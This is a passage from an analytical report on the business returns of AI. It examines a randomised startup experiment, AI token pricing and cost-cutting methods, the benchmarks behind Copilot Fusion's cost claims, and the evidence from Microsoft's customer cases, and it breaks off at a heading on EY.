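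Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning studied a related difficulty, which they call the mapping problem, in *Mapping AI into Production* (March 2026). A firm has to discover where and how AI creates value in its work. People tend to start with the tasks in front of them, such as drafting emails. But speeding up one step may do little for the firm, as with Anthropic's code, and the best use may involve several departments.

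In *Redesigning Workflows for AI*, Nielsen describes an example used in the experiment. Collecting payments from business customers usually took eight steps, with clerks copying information between spreadsheets, accounting software and bank websites. An AI writing assistant could help a clerk send reminders faster, but most of the copying would remain. The startup FazeShift automated the whole sequence and left people to handle the exceptions. A clerk trying to speed up their own part of the job probably wouldn't have thought of this.

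### The experiment with 515 startups

The experiment took place in an online training programme for startups that began in September 2025. It randomly assigned 255 firms to the treatment group and 260 to the control group. The median firm had four people. Every firm received about $25,000 in credits for AI services and other tools, along with three hours of technical training a week.

The groups differed mainly in a weekly one-hour workshop. Treated founders studied how other firms had reorganised their work around AI, using before-and-after diagrams. Control founders learned standard startup methods, such as identifying their ideal customer and testing ideas cheaply. The experiment therefore compared two kinds of guidance. If the standard workshops led control founders to spend more time testing ideas before selling anything, that could explain some of the difference in early revenue.

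Kim, Kim and Koning (2025) registered their primary and secondary outcomes for *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* in advance, which makes it harder to pick out the best-looking results afterwards.

| Outcome | Treated firms compared with control firms | Place in the registered plan |
|---|---|---|
| Uses found for AI | 44% more (8.8 against 6.1) | Primary |
| Winning paying customers | 18% more likely (11 percentage points) | Having customers was part of a primary index |
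| Tasks completed | 12% more | Secondary |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as much | Secondary |
| Outside investment sought | 39.5% less | Secondary |
| Demand for labour | No change | Secondary |

The increase in AI uses is the best-supported result, because it was a primary outcome and two people independently checked every use founders reported. But founders who had spent weeks hearing about uses of AI may have been better at noticing and reporting their own. The extra tasks were mostly internal work, such as building products and financial models. Treated firms did no more selling or meeting with investors than untreated firms.

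### How much weight the revenue figure can bear

The revenue figures came from founders' weekly reports. In *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, Buteau reports that only 1.6% of firms dropped out and that the measurement period was ten weeks. Founders know roughly what they have earned, so self-reporting is less of a concern here than it is for time saved. But ten weeks is so short that signing a single contract in week nine instead of week eleven could make a large difference to a four-person firm's measured revenue.

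Most of the revenue gain was at the top. When the firms in each group are ranked by revenue, the treated firms at or above the 90th percentile (roughly the top 26 in a group of 255) were much further ahead of their control counterparts than those lower down. These weren't necessarily the firms with the best start, since thinkingaides notes in *The Mapping Problem* that the effects generally didn't depend on how far a firm had progressed before the programme.

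When revenue is concentrated like this, a few firms can account for most of the average. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a startup that went from no revenue to $40,000 during the programme. If the average control firm earned a hypothetical $2,000, a group of 250 would earn $500,000 in total. Another 11 firms like that startup would raise the total to $940,000, almost 1.9 times as much.

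The registered plan included capping extreme values at the 90th and 95th percentiles. This would prevent one extremely successful firm from producing the whole result, but a dozen good firms could still have a large effect. Neither the paper's abstract nor Harvard's account includes a margin of error for the 1.9 figure. Because so few firms probably account for most of the gain, the true figure could be much lower or higher.

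Treated firms were apparently no more likely than control firms to have revenue. According to thinkingaides, a chart in the paper shows that 48.1% of control firms and 46.6% of treated firms had revenue. Only about a third had revenue when the programme began, so the chart probably shows a later date. If so, the gain came from some firms earning more revenue rather than from more firms having any.

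Buteau also estimates that each additional AI use raised revenue by 26%. This adds little independent support because treated firms had 2.7 more uses on average, and 26% growth compounded 2.7 times gives almost exactly the same factor of 1.9. The estimate also assumes that the workshops raised revenue only by increasing the number of uses, although they may also have given founders better ideas about pricing or which product to build.

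Nielsen presents the experiment as evidence of how to make AI profitable, but its revenue results don't show whether the firms made more profit. The credits made AI cheap or free for these firms, while ordinary customers would have to pay for it. Founders planned to seek about $220,000 less in outside investment, but that isn't a measured cost saving. thinkingaides adds that the experiment counted tasks without measuring errors, and that one firm used AI to plan clinical trials, where a serious mistake might not show up for years.

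Survival was one of the primary outcomes, but it was due to be measured six months after the programme, and the March paper came before then. *Learning to Quit?*, an earlier experiment, randomly assigned intensive training among 553 American startups. The trained startups were more likely to close, and closed sooner, while those that survived raised more money and had higher revenue. Judging such a programme only by its survivors would make it look better than it was, although closing a hopeless business early can also save its founders money.

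### How far this supports Microsoft's remedy

The startup experiment supports an important part of Microsoft's case. Both groups had similar tools and technical training, but the firms that learned where to use AI appear to have done better. Access therefore wasn't the only obstacle, and customers that have bought thousands of licences may still benefit from help deciding how to use them.

The experiment is weaker evidence for placing engineers with customers. The treatment was information, delivered to many firms at once for an hour a week. If that produces most of the gain, customers should start with workshops, which cost far less than a team of engineers. The experiment does not show how much more an embedded team would add.

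A large company would probably need more than information. The founder of a four-person startup can try a new way of working the day after hearing about it, while an employee at an insurer may need approval from the claims, legal and IT departments. Someone at the insurer also has to connect the agent to a 20-year-old database. Researchers at Wharton who interviewed staff at studios found that attempts to automate whole workflows ran into unwritten rules and undocumented knowledge. Engineers who spend months on site can learn some of this by watching and asking questions, which they couldn't do in a workshop.

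But embedded engineers don't automatically have the authority to use what they learn. The Copilot trial found no change in meetings, which no worker could change alone. An outside engineer can't order a department to hold fewer meetings either. The startups also had few old routines to disrupt. At a company like Unilever, results may follow a J-curve, falling before they rise, so ten weeks of results might show only the fall.

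### A direct test of embedded engineers

To test Althoff's claim that the engineers produce measurable outcomes, Microsoft could recruit customers that want help with a similar process, such as handling claims or purchasing, and randomly assign them to three groups:

- A standard group gets the products, a fixed amount of usage credit and ordinary technical support.
- A guidance group gets all of this plus workshops and a few days of help in mapping where AI could be useful.
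- An engineer group gets the same products, credit and guidance, plus a team on site for perhaps nine months.

Comparing the guidance group with the standard group would measure the value of guidance, and comparing the engineer group with the guidance group would measure the extra value of embedding engineers. Without the guidance group, Microsoft could not tell whether a few workshops would have worked as well as embedded engineers.

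Before random assignment, each customer would choose its main outcome, such as the cost of settling a claim correctly, including the full price of the engineers' time. Independent auditors would collect the figures from the customer's records for at least two or three years, including a period after the engineers had left. Customers that abandoned the project would still be counted in their assigned group.

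The number of customers needed depends on how much their results vary. A common rule of thumb, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, is:

Customers per group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation of results ÷ difference to detect)²

If the change in cost per claim has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, Microsoft needs about 64 customers in each of three groups, or 192 in all, to detect a difference of 10 points. Its trial run before the launch covered 164 customers. Under the same assumption, splitting them into two equal groups could have detected a difference of about 9 points, if their projects had been similar enough to compare.

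Microsoft can't help every customer at once, so it could fairly use a lottery to decide who gets engineers first. But customers on the waiting list would have to wait long enough for slow gains to appear, perhaps two years, and many would hire a consulting firm in the meantime. Microsoft might also use what the engineers learned to improve its products, which would help the other groups and make the engineers' contribution look smaller. A company with many similar plants or branches could avoid some of these problems by randomly choosing which of its sites get engineers first, though staff at the other sites might copy what they saw.

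None of the experiments described here is a trial of this kind. *AI Agents and Entrepreneurial Performance*, a registered trial, randomly assigns teams of founders to two conditions at a short software-building event and assesses their products and business strategies. The trial may show whether agents help a new team build something quickly, but it won't test whether a supplier's engineers can change how an established company works.

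## What AI use costs and how guidance could lower it

Unlike the startups in the training experiment, most companies pay for their own AI, and many companies' bills have grown even though the price of a token has fallen steeply. They can often cut those bills by half or more, and Althoff is offering to help them do so when he promises the right model at the right price. But a lower AI bill greatly improves a project's return only if the bill is a large part of the project's costs. When employees check everything the AI produces, their time can easily cost more than the AI.

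### How suppliers charge

Per-user pricing is the easiest for a customer to budget for. Microsoft's *Introducing the First Frontier Suite built on Intelligence + Trust* lists a bundle of office software, Copilot and Agent 365 at $99 per user, so a firm can calculate its bill from the number of users.

Under per-token pricing, the customer pays for the text the model reads (input) and the text it writes (output), which usually costs several times more per token:

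Cost = (input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price)

GitHub charges for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 this way inside Copilot, at the model provider's list price (GitHub, 2026). Since October, GitHub's enterprise customers have also been able to use every Copilot feature without a separate subscription and pay only for the AI credits they use, according to *GitHub Universe* (Constantin, 2026).

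A supplier can also charge a fixed price per agent run. The customer can then compare that price with what an employee costs for the same job, and the supplier bears the risk that a run takes longer than usual. The customer still needs to check whether it pays for failed runs. Some products combine pricing methods. Copilot Cowork, for example, requires a licence for each user and also charges for usage.

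Flat fees can hide how much heavy use costs. The software developer Willison (2026) calculated that he was using about $1,000 of tokens a month from each of Anthropic and OpenAI, while paying each company $100 for an individual plan. Large companies can't buy those plans. Angelo (2026) reported in the Fortune article *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months* that Anthropic has moved its business pricing from a flat fee to metered use.

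### Why agents make bills larger and harder to forecast

A chatbot reads a question and writes an answer, but an agent may take dozens of steps. At each step, the software normally sends the model the whole history of the task again. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and files and adds 5,000 tokens at every step. Over 40 steps the model reads 4.3 million tokens. Over 80 steps it reads 16.6 million, nearly four times as many. If a mistake halfway through adds steps, an ordinary task can become very expensive.

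A programming task can use millions of tokens. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measured an average of 7.2 million tokens per task for one system and about twice as many for a rival (*GitHub Copilot Fusion orchestrates Anthropic and OpenAI models*, 2026). The same agent can also use different numbers of tokens on the same task. When GitHub ran each combination of agent and model at least five times on its test tasks, both the cost and the share of tasks completed varied between runs.

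Over thousands of tasks, these random differences largely cancel out. It is much harder to forecast how many tasks employees will give to agents and how long those tasks will be. A finance department can use its hiring plans to estimate how many licences it will need next year, but it has no similar way to predict what uses its engineers will find for agents.

Total spending on AI can rise even as prices fall. Rogelberg (2026), in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*, cites a brief from the consulting firm Bain, which found that the cost of tokens halved between December 2024 and 2025 while the number consumed grew by 450%. These figures imply that spending rose to about 2.75 times its earlier level (5.5 × 0.5). Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after a 19th-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. The extra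 spending may be worthwhile if the additional uses are valuable. Angelo also cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that running advanced models will cost AI companies 90% less in 2030 than in 2025. Gartner doesn't expect business customers to save as much, because agents need more tokens per task and suppliers will keep some of the savings.

FinOps Foundation's *State of FinOps 2026* (2026) reports that 98% of respondents manage AI spending, up from 63% in 2025 and 31% in 2024. The survey's 1,192 respondents were drawn from people who practise FinOps, the management of technology costs, so companies where nobody tracks AI spending are unlikely to appear in it. The question covered what teams managed "today and in the next 12 months", so the 98% probably includes some teams that hadn't started yet.

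Organisations can manage their AI spending without understanding it. The respondents' main difficulties were seeing what AI costs, dividing the cost between departments and working out what it is worth. One said, "Is your AI providing value? No one can answer that question yet." Many organisations had also told their teams to pay for AI out of savings made elsewhere, which gives those teams a strong reason to look for cheaper ways to run it.

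### Did Uber spend its 2026 budget in four months?

Uber is the best-known example of an overrun, and the claim that it exceeded its budget is well supported. In *Uber CTO Shows How Claude Code Can Blow Up AI Budgets*, published in The Information, Bratton (2026) quoted Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, as saying "the budget I thought I would need is blown away already". Bratton wrote that this happened "just a few months into 2026", mainly because of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Naga gave the interview in April, so "four months" is a fair approximation of how long the budget lasted. Angelo describes it as the budget for AI coding tools, while other reports call it the AI budget.

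Uber may have run through its budget because the budget was too low, so the overrun alone doesn't show that it wasted money. Willison pointed out that Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have known how popular programming agents would become. Uber had also encouraged heavy use by ranking its engineers and teams on internal leaderboards. This rewarded people for using tokens whether or not the result was useful, a practice that became known as "tokenmaxxing".

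Andrew Macdonald, Uber's president and chief operating officer, gave better evidence of a problem with returns. When he was asked on a podcast about the connection between the company's growing use of Claude Code and better features for its customers, he said, "That link is not there yet." He allowed that Uber might be releasing more features and said this was hard to show. Willison thinks some headlines about this remark and Naga's were overblown. Cost specialists in the FinOps survey also found the value of AI hard to determine.

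Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 of tokens a month for each agentic coding tool, a spokesperson told Bloomberg (*Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs*, 2026). Willison calculated that an engineer using two tools could spend up to $36,000 a year, about 11% of the median pay package for Uber's software engineers in the United States. Such a high limit suggests that Uber still saw some value in the tools.

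By August, Naga was reporting a lower cost per token after Uber had quadrupled the number of employees using frontier tools. As Rogelberg noted, he didn't say in his post whether Uber's total computing use had risen or fallen. Later that month, Axios' *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (2026) reported that costs had fallen while use grew, and described several of the methods used to cut them.

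### Six ways to cut the bill

Model routing saves money when people would otherwise use an expensive model for everything. In GitHub's launch announcement for its routing system, an engineer at AT&T said developers would often pick a powerful model for a complex task and forget to switch back. Some routers use a cascade, in which a cheap model attempts the task first, another model checks its answer, and a stronger model takes over if the answer fails. If the cheap attempt costs 20 cents, the check costs 5 cents and the strong model costs $1, the cascade is cheaper as long as fewer than 75% of tasks go on to the strong model. This calculation leaves out bad answers that pass the check, which an employee or a customer may discover later at much greater cost.

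Routing is easier for a company that has followed Althoff's advice not to tie its system to one model. Microsoft's *Optimizing the frontier* gives another reason for that advice: any model could become unavailable, for example after a security incident.

Smaller models can save far more on narrow, repetitive work, especially if engineers fine-tune them (train them further on examples of the task). According to Microsoft, AT&T has a custom version of Code 2 Flash, a Microsoft model, that does better than OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at standard analysis of AT&T's 5G network and costs a fiftieth as much. AT&T uses a larger model for more complex work. Alaska Airlines has a tuned model that classifies aircraft reports with 91% accuracy, also better than GPT-6.1 Sol, but someone still has to deal with the other 9%. The savings have to cover the cost of preparing the examples, training the model and retesting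 it when the work changes. Microsoft is offering licences to the weights of its own models (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) first through Frontier Company, so Frontier Company's engineers have a Microsoft product to recommend when a customer asks for something cheaper.

Caching stores text the model has already processed, so the customer pays less when an agent sends it again. Suppose input normally costs $5 per million tokens, but a tenth of that from the cache. Resending a 200,000-token session then costs 10 cents if the cache still holds it and $1 if not. Axios reports that Uber lengthened its cache from five minutes to an hour because engineers often left sessions idle for more than five minutes. A longer cache doesn't change the answers, so the risk to quality is low. But a supplier may charge more to keep text for longer, and that money is wasted if the engineer doesn't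 come back. Changing models in the middle of a task can mean paying to process the history again, which can cancel out what a router saves.

Batching means collecting jobs and sending them together for processing when the supplier has spare capacity. OpenAI and Anthropic have both offered about half off for jobs that can wait up to a day. Batching suits a monthly review of old contracts, but not a customer waiting in a chat or an agent that needs each answer before it can take its next step. A mistake in the instructions can also spoil the whole batch before anyone sees a result.

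Shorter context reduces the number of tokens the agent sends at each step. If the 80-step agent described earlier never sent more than its latest 100,000 tokens, it would send about 7.1 million in total instead of 16.6 million. Uber limits interactive sessions to 400,000 tokens, even for models that can handle a million. But the agent may lose an instruction or a fact it needs later, and use up the saving by repeating work. Removing old text can also stop the cache from working, so combining methods may save less than the sum of what each is expected to save.

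Spending limits are the only method here that guarantees a maximum bill, but they stop useful work along with waste unless employees can get an exception quickly. People Matters lists approval processes as part of Uber's policy. Uber also shows engineers the running cost of a session on screen, so they can notice an expensive mistake before they reach the limit. Managers can't tell from either measure whether the work was worth the money.

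### What Copilot Fusion's 77% was compared with

Copilot Fusion, Microsoft's main public example of model routing, went on general release on 28 October 2026 for programming work in GitHub Copilot. A developer chooses one of three levels of effort (Standard, High or Max). For each request, Fusion selects one model, a cascade of models, or a pair in which one model writes the answer and the other criticises it. GitHub charges the normal rate for each model Fusion uses (GitHub, 2026).

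On the day of the launch, Nadella wrote that Fusion delivered frontier-level quality 40% faster and at up to 77% lower cost, according to Constantin. The two percentages come from different tests. *GitHub Copilot Fusion mixes models to achieve near-Opus 5.5 coding performance* (Franzen, 2026) explains that 77% was the largest reduction in estimated cost in GitHub's own tests with DeepSWE, a set of difficult changes to large programs. Those tests compared Fusion High and Max with frontier models running in the same Copilot software. GitHub's 40% figure compares the time Fusion Max took on the Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index with the time taken by Claude Code using Claude Opus 5.5. The average saving on that index was 51% at launch.

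The independent figure has since improved. In a newer version of the index, Fusion Max ranked first and cost 67% less than Claude Code with Opus 5.5, according to 凤凰网's *GitHub Copilot Fusion登顶AI编程智能体榜，任务成本最高降67%* (2026), a Chinese news report from December. By then, Nadella was also using that figure.

The choice of comparison affects the result more than anything else:

| Test | Fusion setting | Compared with | Change in cost per task with Fusion | Fusion's quality score |
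|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, October | Max | Claude Code with Opus 5.5 | −51% ($5.59 against $11.42) | 2 points lower |
| DeepSWE, run by GitHub, 3 November | High | Opus 5.5 | −82% ($0.87 against $4.92) | 0.9 points higher |
| DeepSWE, run by GitHub, 3 November | Max | Opus 5.5 | +1% ($4.97 against $4.92) | 3.6 points higher |
| DeepSWE, run by GitHub, 3 November | High | GPT-6.1 Sol | +61% ($0.87 against $0.54) | 1.1 points higher |
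| Terminal-Bench 4.1, November | Max | Opus 5.5 | −57% | 5.4 points higher |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1, November | Max | Claude Fable 5.2 | −88% | 5.4 points higher |
| Artificial Analysis, December | Max | Claude Code with Opus 5.5 | −67% ($4.13 against $12.61) | Ranked first overall |

The DeepSWE figures for 3 November come from *GitHub Copilot Fusion* (Thornton, 2026), and those for Terminal-Bench come from an update by GitHub (2026). On DeepSWE, a company using Opus 5.5 for everything would cut its costs by about four-fifths by moving to Fusion High, but one that had already chosen GPT-6.1 Sol would pay 61% more to switch, for a hardly better result.

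These small differences in quality may be due to chance. Thornton notes that the DeepSWE test had only 113 tasks, so the 2.7-point gap between Fusion High and Max is about three tasks. Max costs $4.10 more per task, so if the gap is real, each additional task it solves costs about $152. That would be worth paying to save an engineer a day of work, but not half an hour.

GitHub had also used DeepSWE while developing Fusion's forerunner. GitHub's *Project HydraFusion* describes repeatedly refining the routing rules on DeepSWE and two other sets of tests, then reports the best version's results on the same three. The estimated savings compared with Claude Opus 5 were 67%, 65% and 36%. A system adjusted on particular tests will usually do somewhat better on them than on new work, so the savings measured by Artificial Analysis are more convincing.

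So Nadella's claim holds as a maximum for programming tasks when the comparison is with expensive frontier models. The overall scores can reasonably be called frontier-level, though Fusion scored five points below Claude Code with Opus 5.5 on FrontierCode, one of the three parts of the October index. These tests don't measure what routing would save on insurance claims or invoices, where checking an answer may be harder than running a program's tests.

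### An invented example: 10,000 invoices a month

Suppose a firm handles 10,000 invoices a month, and each costs $6 in labour. It spends $600,000 to set up an AI system that costs $0.40 per invoice. An employee reviews every result, at $1 each, and redoes 15% of the invoices by hand, at $6 each. Maintenance costs $7,000 a month.

Without AI, the labour costs $60,000 a month. With AI, the firm still pays $10,000 for review and $9,000 for the 1,500 invoices that employees redo, so it saves $41,000 of labour. Subtracting $4,000 for the AI and $7,000 for upkeep leaves a net benefit of $30,000 a month:

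Payback = $600,000 ÷ $30,000 = 20 months

The table changes one part of the example at a time. In the second case the firm uses a cheaper model that makes more mistakes. In the third it keeps the original model, but only half of the labour saved becomes cash. In the fourth the model costs $3 per invoice and all the labour saved becomes cash.

| Per month | $0.40 model | $0.05 model, 20% redone | $0.40 model, half becomes cash | $3 model |
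|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour without AI | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Review | −$10,000 | −$10,000 | −$10,000 | −$10,000 |
| Redone by hand | −$9,000 | −$12,000 | −$9,000 | −$9,000 |
| Labour saved | $41,000 | $38,000 | $41,000 | $41,000 |
| Part that becomes cash | $41,000 | $38,000 | $20,500 | $41,000 |
| AI | −$4,000 | −$500 | −$4,000 | −$30,000 |
| Upkeep | −$7,000 | −$7,000 | −$7,000 | −$7,000 |
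| Net benefit | $30,000 | $30,500 | $9,500 | $4,000 |
| Payback | 20 months | 19.7 months | 63 months | 150 months |

The $0.05 model costs 87.5% less than the $0.40 one, but it shortens the payback by only about ten days. It saves $3,500 a month on AI and adds $3,000 of labour. The firm breaks even on the change when the extra mistakes cost as much as the lower price saves:

Extra share redone = $0.35 ÷ $6 ≈ 5.8 percentage points

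If employees had to redo more than about 20.8% of the invoices, the cheaper model would cost more overall. Even at 20%, the firm saves only $500 a month, so it would need more than eight years to recover a $50,000 upfront investment in fine-tuning that model.

If the AI were free and made the same number of mistakes, the payback period would still be 17.6 months. Reviewing only half of the invoices would save $5,000 a month, more than the whole AI bill, provided the firm could tell which ones were safe to skip. Halving the set-up cost would halve the payback period to ten months. An engineer who understands invoices could help more with reducing review and set-up costs than with choosing a model.

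As with the time Copilot saved NHS staff, the labour saved here may not all become cash. If only half of it does, the payback period more than triples. The cheaper model helps more in this case, cutting the period from 63 months to 52, because every dollar saved on the AI bill is cash, while only half of the additional labour saved is. The firm would still gain far more by finding useful work for the other half of the time saved.

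Model prices matter most in the fourth case, where AI costs use up $30,000 of the $41,000 saved. A 77% price cut with no loss of quality would shorten the payback period from 150 months to about 22. The same cut would shorten it only from 20 months to about 18 for the $0.40 model. A customer considering Microsoft's advice on models should first work out how much of its total cost is the AI bill. Long agent runs are more likely to resemble the fourth case, while short tasks with careful human review are more likely to resemble the first.

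Programming agents often run for a long time, but programmers' time is expensive too. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms and found that programming agents made code reviews longer and led to more revisions, which limited the gain in finished software. In October, Fusion Max saved $5.83 per task compared with Claude Code using Opus 5.5. At the median pay Willison quotes for Uber's engineers, that saving pays for about two minutes of an engineer's time, so it disappears if the cheaper system's work takes three minutes longer to check.

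## What customer cases and similar programmes show

Microsoft has cited LSEG, Land O'Lakes, Unilever, Novo Nordisk and Siemens as examples of its approach. Of the five, only Novo Nordisk has given a before-and-after figure for work with Microsoft's engineers. The customers' statements about that work don't include costs, so an outsider can't calculate ROI for any of the five.

### Novo Nordisk's 50 ideas a quarter

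Novo Nordisk's researchers wanted a faster way to check new ideas against the company's past clinical trials. According to Healthcare Digital's *Microsoft & Novo Nordisk*, teams used to spend months on a hypothesis and often found too little evidence to continue. Novo Nordisk worked with Microsoft's forward-deployed engineers to build an agent that takes a scientific question in ordinary language, writes and runs code to analyse the trial data, and explains the result. The data cover more than 200,000 patient-years (a patient-year is one patient followed for a year).

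Sid Prabhu, who heads the company's AI work on these data, said his team might once have been able to pursue five to ten strong ideas a quarter. "Now we can evaluate more than 50," he said. Microsoft repeated the figures in its fiscal-year review.

This is a real measure with a baseline, but the baseline may count ideas pursued, while the new figure counts ideas evaluated. Pursuing an idea can take much more work than evaluating one. If the team used to evaluate 30 ideas to find ten worth pursuing, its capacity has grown from 30 to 50, much less than a fivefold increase. The baseline also seems to be Prabhu's estimate of what the team could have managed, not a count of what it did.

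Testing more ideas also produces more false leads. Suppose the analysis wrongly supports one bad idea in 20. A team that tests eight bad ideas a quarter will get a false lead about every seven or eight months, while a team that tests 50 will get two or three a quarter. Novo Nordisk has biostatisticians and other experts check the agent's results before they influence major decisions. These checks should catch many of the false leads, but they take up the time of the scarce specialists, which the company wanted to save.

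Healthcare Digital says the agent already cuts analysis time "from weeks to minutes", while Microsoft says Novo Nordisk expects it to. Microsoft's version is probably safer to rely on, because a supplier has little reason to understate its own success.

The financial return depends on whether better early choices lead to more successful drugs, and the company won't know that for years. The agent's effect will also be hard to isolate because the company has a second, wider AI programme with a different supplier, according to ERP Today's *Novo Nordisk, OpenAI Bring AI Into Core Operations*.

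### LSEG and Siemens put AI into products they sell

Users of LSEG's new Workspace AI Search feature can ask it to compare two companies, for example, and get an answer drawn from market data, filings and Reuters news, with citations to the sources. LSEG's *Act with the same confidence at a new speed* announces the feature's general release in Workspace and Microsoft Teams, with Copilot to follow. Abhay Pradhan, who heads AI engineering at LSEG, says on Microsoft's page for the unit that the two companies' engineers built it together.

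In LSEG's *Workspace AI capabilities*, Akansha Goyal, the head of AI product for Workspace, says that users traditionally spent hours on work they can now start with a simple question, and that customers have given "very positive feedback". She gives no figures for either claim. LSEG would see a return if more clients renewed their subscriptions, or paid more for them, than would have without the search feature. It could have measured this by giving the feature to some clients a year before others.

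LSEG is also an unusual customer. Microsoft's *Empowering the future of financial markets with London Stock Exchange Group* (2022) announced that the company would buy about 4% of LSEG's shares, and that LSEG had committed to spend at least $2.8 billion on Microsoft's cloud services and support. Microsoft expected the partnership and the wider market it opened to bring in $5 billion over ten years. LSEG's continued spending doesn't show whether it is satisfied with the engineers, because it committed to that spending more than three years before Microsoft launched the unit.

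The Siemens case is similar but offers less evidence. Joe Bohman, an executive vice president at Siemens Digital Industries Software, says on the unit's page that Microsoft's engineers helped improve Teamcenter Copilot, an assistant in the software that manufacturers use to manage product designs. He says it lets customers make "quicker and more informed decisions". His statement has no date, no measure of speed and no example of a better decision.

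### Land O'Lakes knows what it wants to measure

Agronomists who advise American farmers have long relied on an 800-page guide to crop protection products from WinField United, the crop business of Land O'Lakes. The cooperative worked with Microsoft to turn the guide into an assistant called Oz, which was still in beta testing when Land O'Lakes (2025) announced it in November 2025. Kell (2025) reported that during the pilot the cooperative was tracking farm yields, the time saved in conversations between agronomists and farmers, and the pressure on its workforce. Leah Anderson, WinField United's president, told Kell she was "very confident" that it could prove the return, but wouldn't say how long the pilot would last.

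WinField United has since launched Oz for corn and soybeans, according to CropLife's *WinField United Launches AI-Powered Oz, Expands BioVerified Designation*. At launch, the company promised recommendations "in seconds" but gave no figures for yields, conversations or staffing.

The staffing measure at least has a baseline, because Anderson said in AgWeb's *WinField United Deploys Artificial Intelligence To Improve Its Agronomic Adviser Retention* that one in four retail agronomists leaves every year. Suppose 400 agronomists get Oz and another 400 don't, and after a year 80 have left the first group and 100 the second. That would be a valuable improvement if Oz caused it, but a gap this large would appear by chance nearly one time in ten. Land O'Lakes would need more people or more years to be confident that Oz made the difference. An effect on yields would be even harder to measure because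 yields depend on the weather, and most of the benefit would go to farmers rather than the cooperative.

Oz was also a pilot, despite the unit's "No pilots" slogan. Senior agronomists from across the US tested its answers before the launch because, as Anderson told Kell, a single bad recommendation could destroy users' trust. The cooperative probably couldn't have skipped this step responsibly. The project began well before Microsoft named Frontier Company, although Althoff presented it as an example of the unit's approach.

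Some of the cost also came earlier, because Land O'Lakes had already moved more than two-thirds of its computer systems to Microsoft's cloud and Novo Nordisk had put its trial data into a common format. A customer starting from scratch would have to pay for this work. Kell cites an estimate from an IBM survey of 1,300 senior decision-makers that dealing with old systems, poor code and disorganised data will account for 18 to 29% of the cost of introducing AI through 2027.

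### Unilever has good figures for other projects

Althoff named Unilever in the launch post without describing any project there. Unilever does publish results, some of them fairly precise, but the best come from its work with Accenture. The two companies use digital twins, virtual models of a factory's equipment fed with live data. Unilever reports that a twin at a deodorant factory in North Carolina predicted 95% of the points where production would be held up, leading to 20% less waste and 10% more capacity. At a soap factory in India, quality defects fell by 30% over four years. Accenture (2026) published the North Carolina figures in June, two weeks before Microsoft's launch. Neither company's account credits Microsoft with them.

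Unilever also uses five AI agents to read orders that arrive as emails, spreadsheets or photographs of paper forms. PYMNTS's *Unilever Cuts Order Processing to 90 Seconds With AI Agents* (2026) reports that the agents enter an order in about 90 seconds, down from 15 to 20 minutes, and that about 2 million of the company's 20 million yearly orders arrive in these formats. If an employee used to work on each order for that whole time, and the agents handled all 2 million, they would save between 450,000 and 620,000 hours a year, or the work of roughly 260 to 360 full-time employees. This estimate doesn't subtract the time people spend on orders the agents get wrong.

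These agents would support Althoff's case only if his engineers had helped build them, and he doesn't mention them in the launch post or on the unit's page. Unilever has several AI suppliers. ITPro's *We must lead this shift* reports that the company has turned to Google Cloud for another business transformation project. When a company with several suppliers announces higher profits, each supplier can plausibly claim some credit, and outsiders can't tell how much each deserves.

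### What is missing from the five cases

The table covers only work that Microsoft or the customer connects with Microsoft.

| Customer | Project | When | Measured result | Baseline | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSEG | AI search in Workspace | On general release; start date missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Land O'Lakes | Oz, an assistant for agronomists | Testing by November 2025, launch in 2026 | Missing | One in four agronomists leaves each year | Missing |
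| Unilever | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Novo Nordisk | Agent that analyses trial data | In use by mid-2026; start date missing | More than 50 ideas evaluated a quarter | Capacity for 5 to 10 ideas a quarter | Missing |
| Siemens | Improvements to Teamcenter Copilot | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |

In the launch post, Microsoft claimed that its approach was "already delivering measurable outcomes" at the first four companies, but it included no measurements. A figure for Novo Nordisk appeared separately, and the other three still have none. Some of the customers may have measured the outcomes privately, but readers have to rely on Althoff's statement.

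### What a supplier's chosen cases can tell a customer

A good case can show that something is possible. The Novo Nordisk case shows drug companies that might have doubted it that an agent can write its own statistical analysis of trial data in a regulated business. They can also learn that Novo Nordisk put its data in order first, ran thousands of automated tests, and kept a statistician in charge of the conclusions. This is useful even if the figure of 50 ideas is an overestimate.

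The customer comments on the unit's page can't show how often such projects succeed. Microsoft ran more than 330 projects in the year before the launch, and the page has comments from six satisfied customers. Even if only one in ten projects had succeeded, Microsoft would have had at least 33 successes to choose from. Readers would learn much more about the success rate from a list of all the projects and their outcomes.

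A case on its own cannot show what caused the result either, because a company that brings in engineers has usually also appointed a senior manager to the project, cleaned its data and decided that the problem is important. Press coverage can make a case seem stronger than it is. Four days after the launch, Estrada (2026) wrote in *Microsoft's Frontier push aims to turn AI spending into measurable returns* that early uses such as LSEG's pointed to "a particularly compelling opportunity in finance". That may be so, but Microsoft's launch post described what LSEG's users could do and did not report what LSEG had earned.

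In its review of the fiscal year, Microsoft tells the stories of 15 organisations but credits its forward-deployed engineers in only one, Novo Nordisk's. Several of the others have better figures. Grandiose Supermarkets reports that an AI shopping assistant raised the share of visits ending in a purchase by 31% and the average basket by 20%. ASM, which makes equipment for chip factories, cut its investigations of compromised laptops from 25 minutes to eight. Engineers may have helped these organisations without being mentioned. If they didn't, some customers are doing very well with the products and ordinary support. Since Microsoft chose all 15 stories for their success, they can't show whether engineers make a difference.

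Only one of the 15 stories includes an ROI over a stated period. A study found that customers of SimCorp One, an investment-management system, earned a 134% return over three years. That figure appears to be for the whole system, not for the AI that SimCorp has added to it.

### EY as customer and partner

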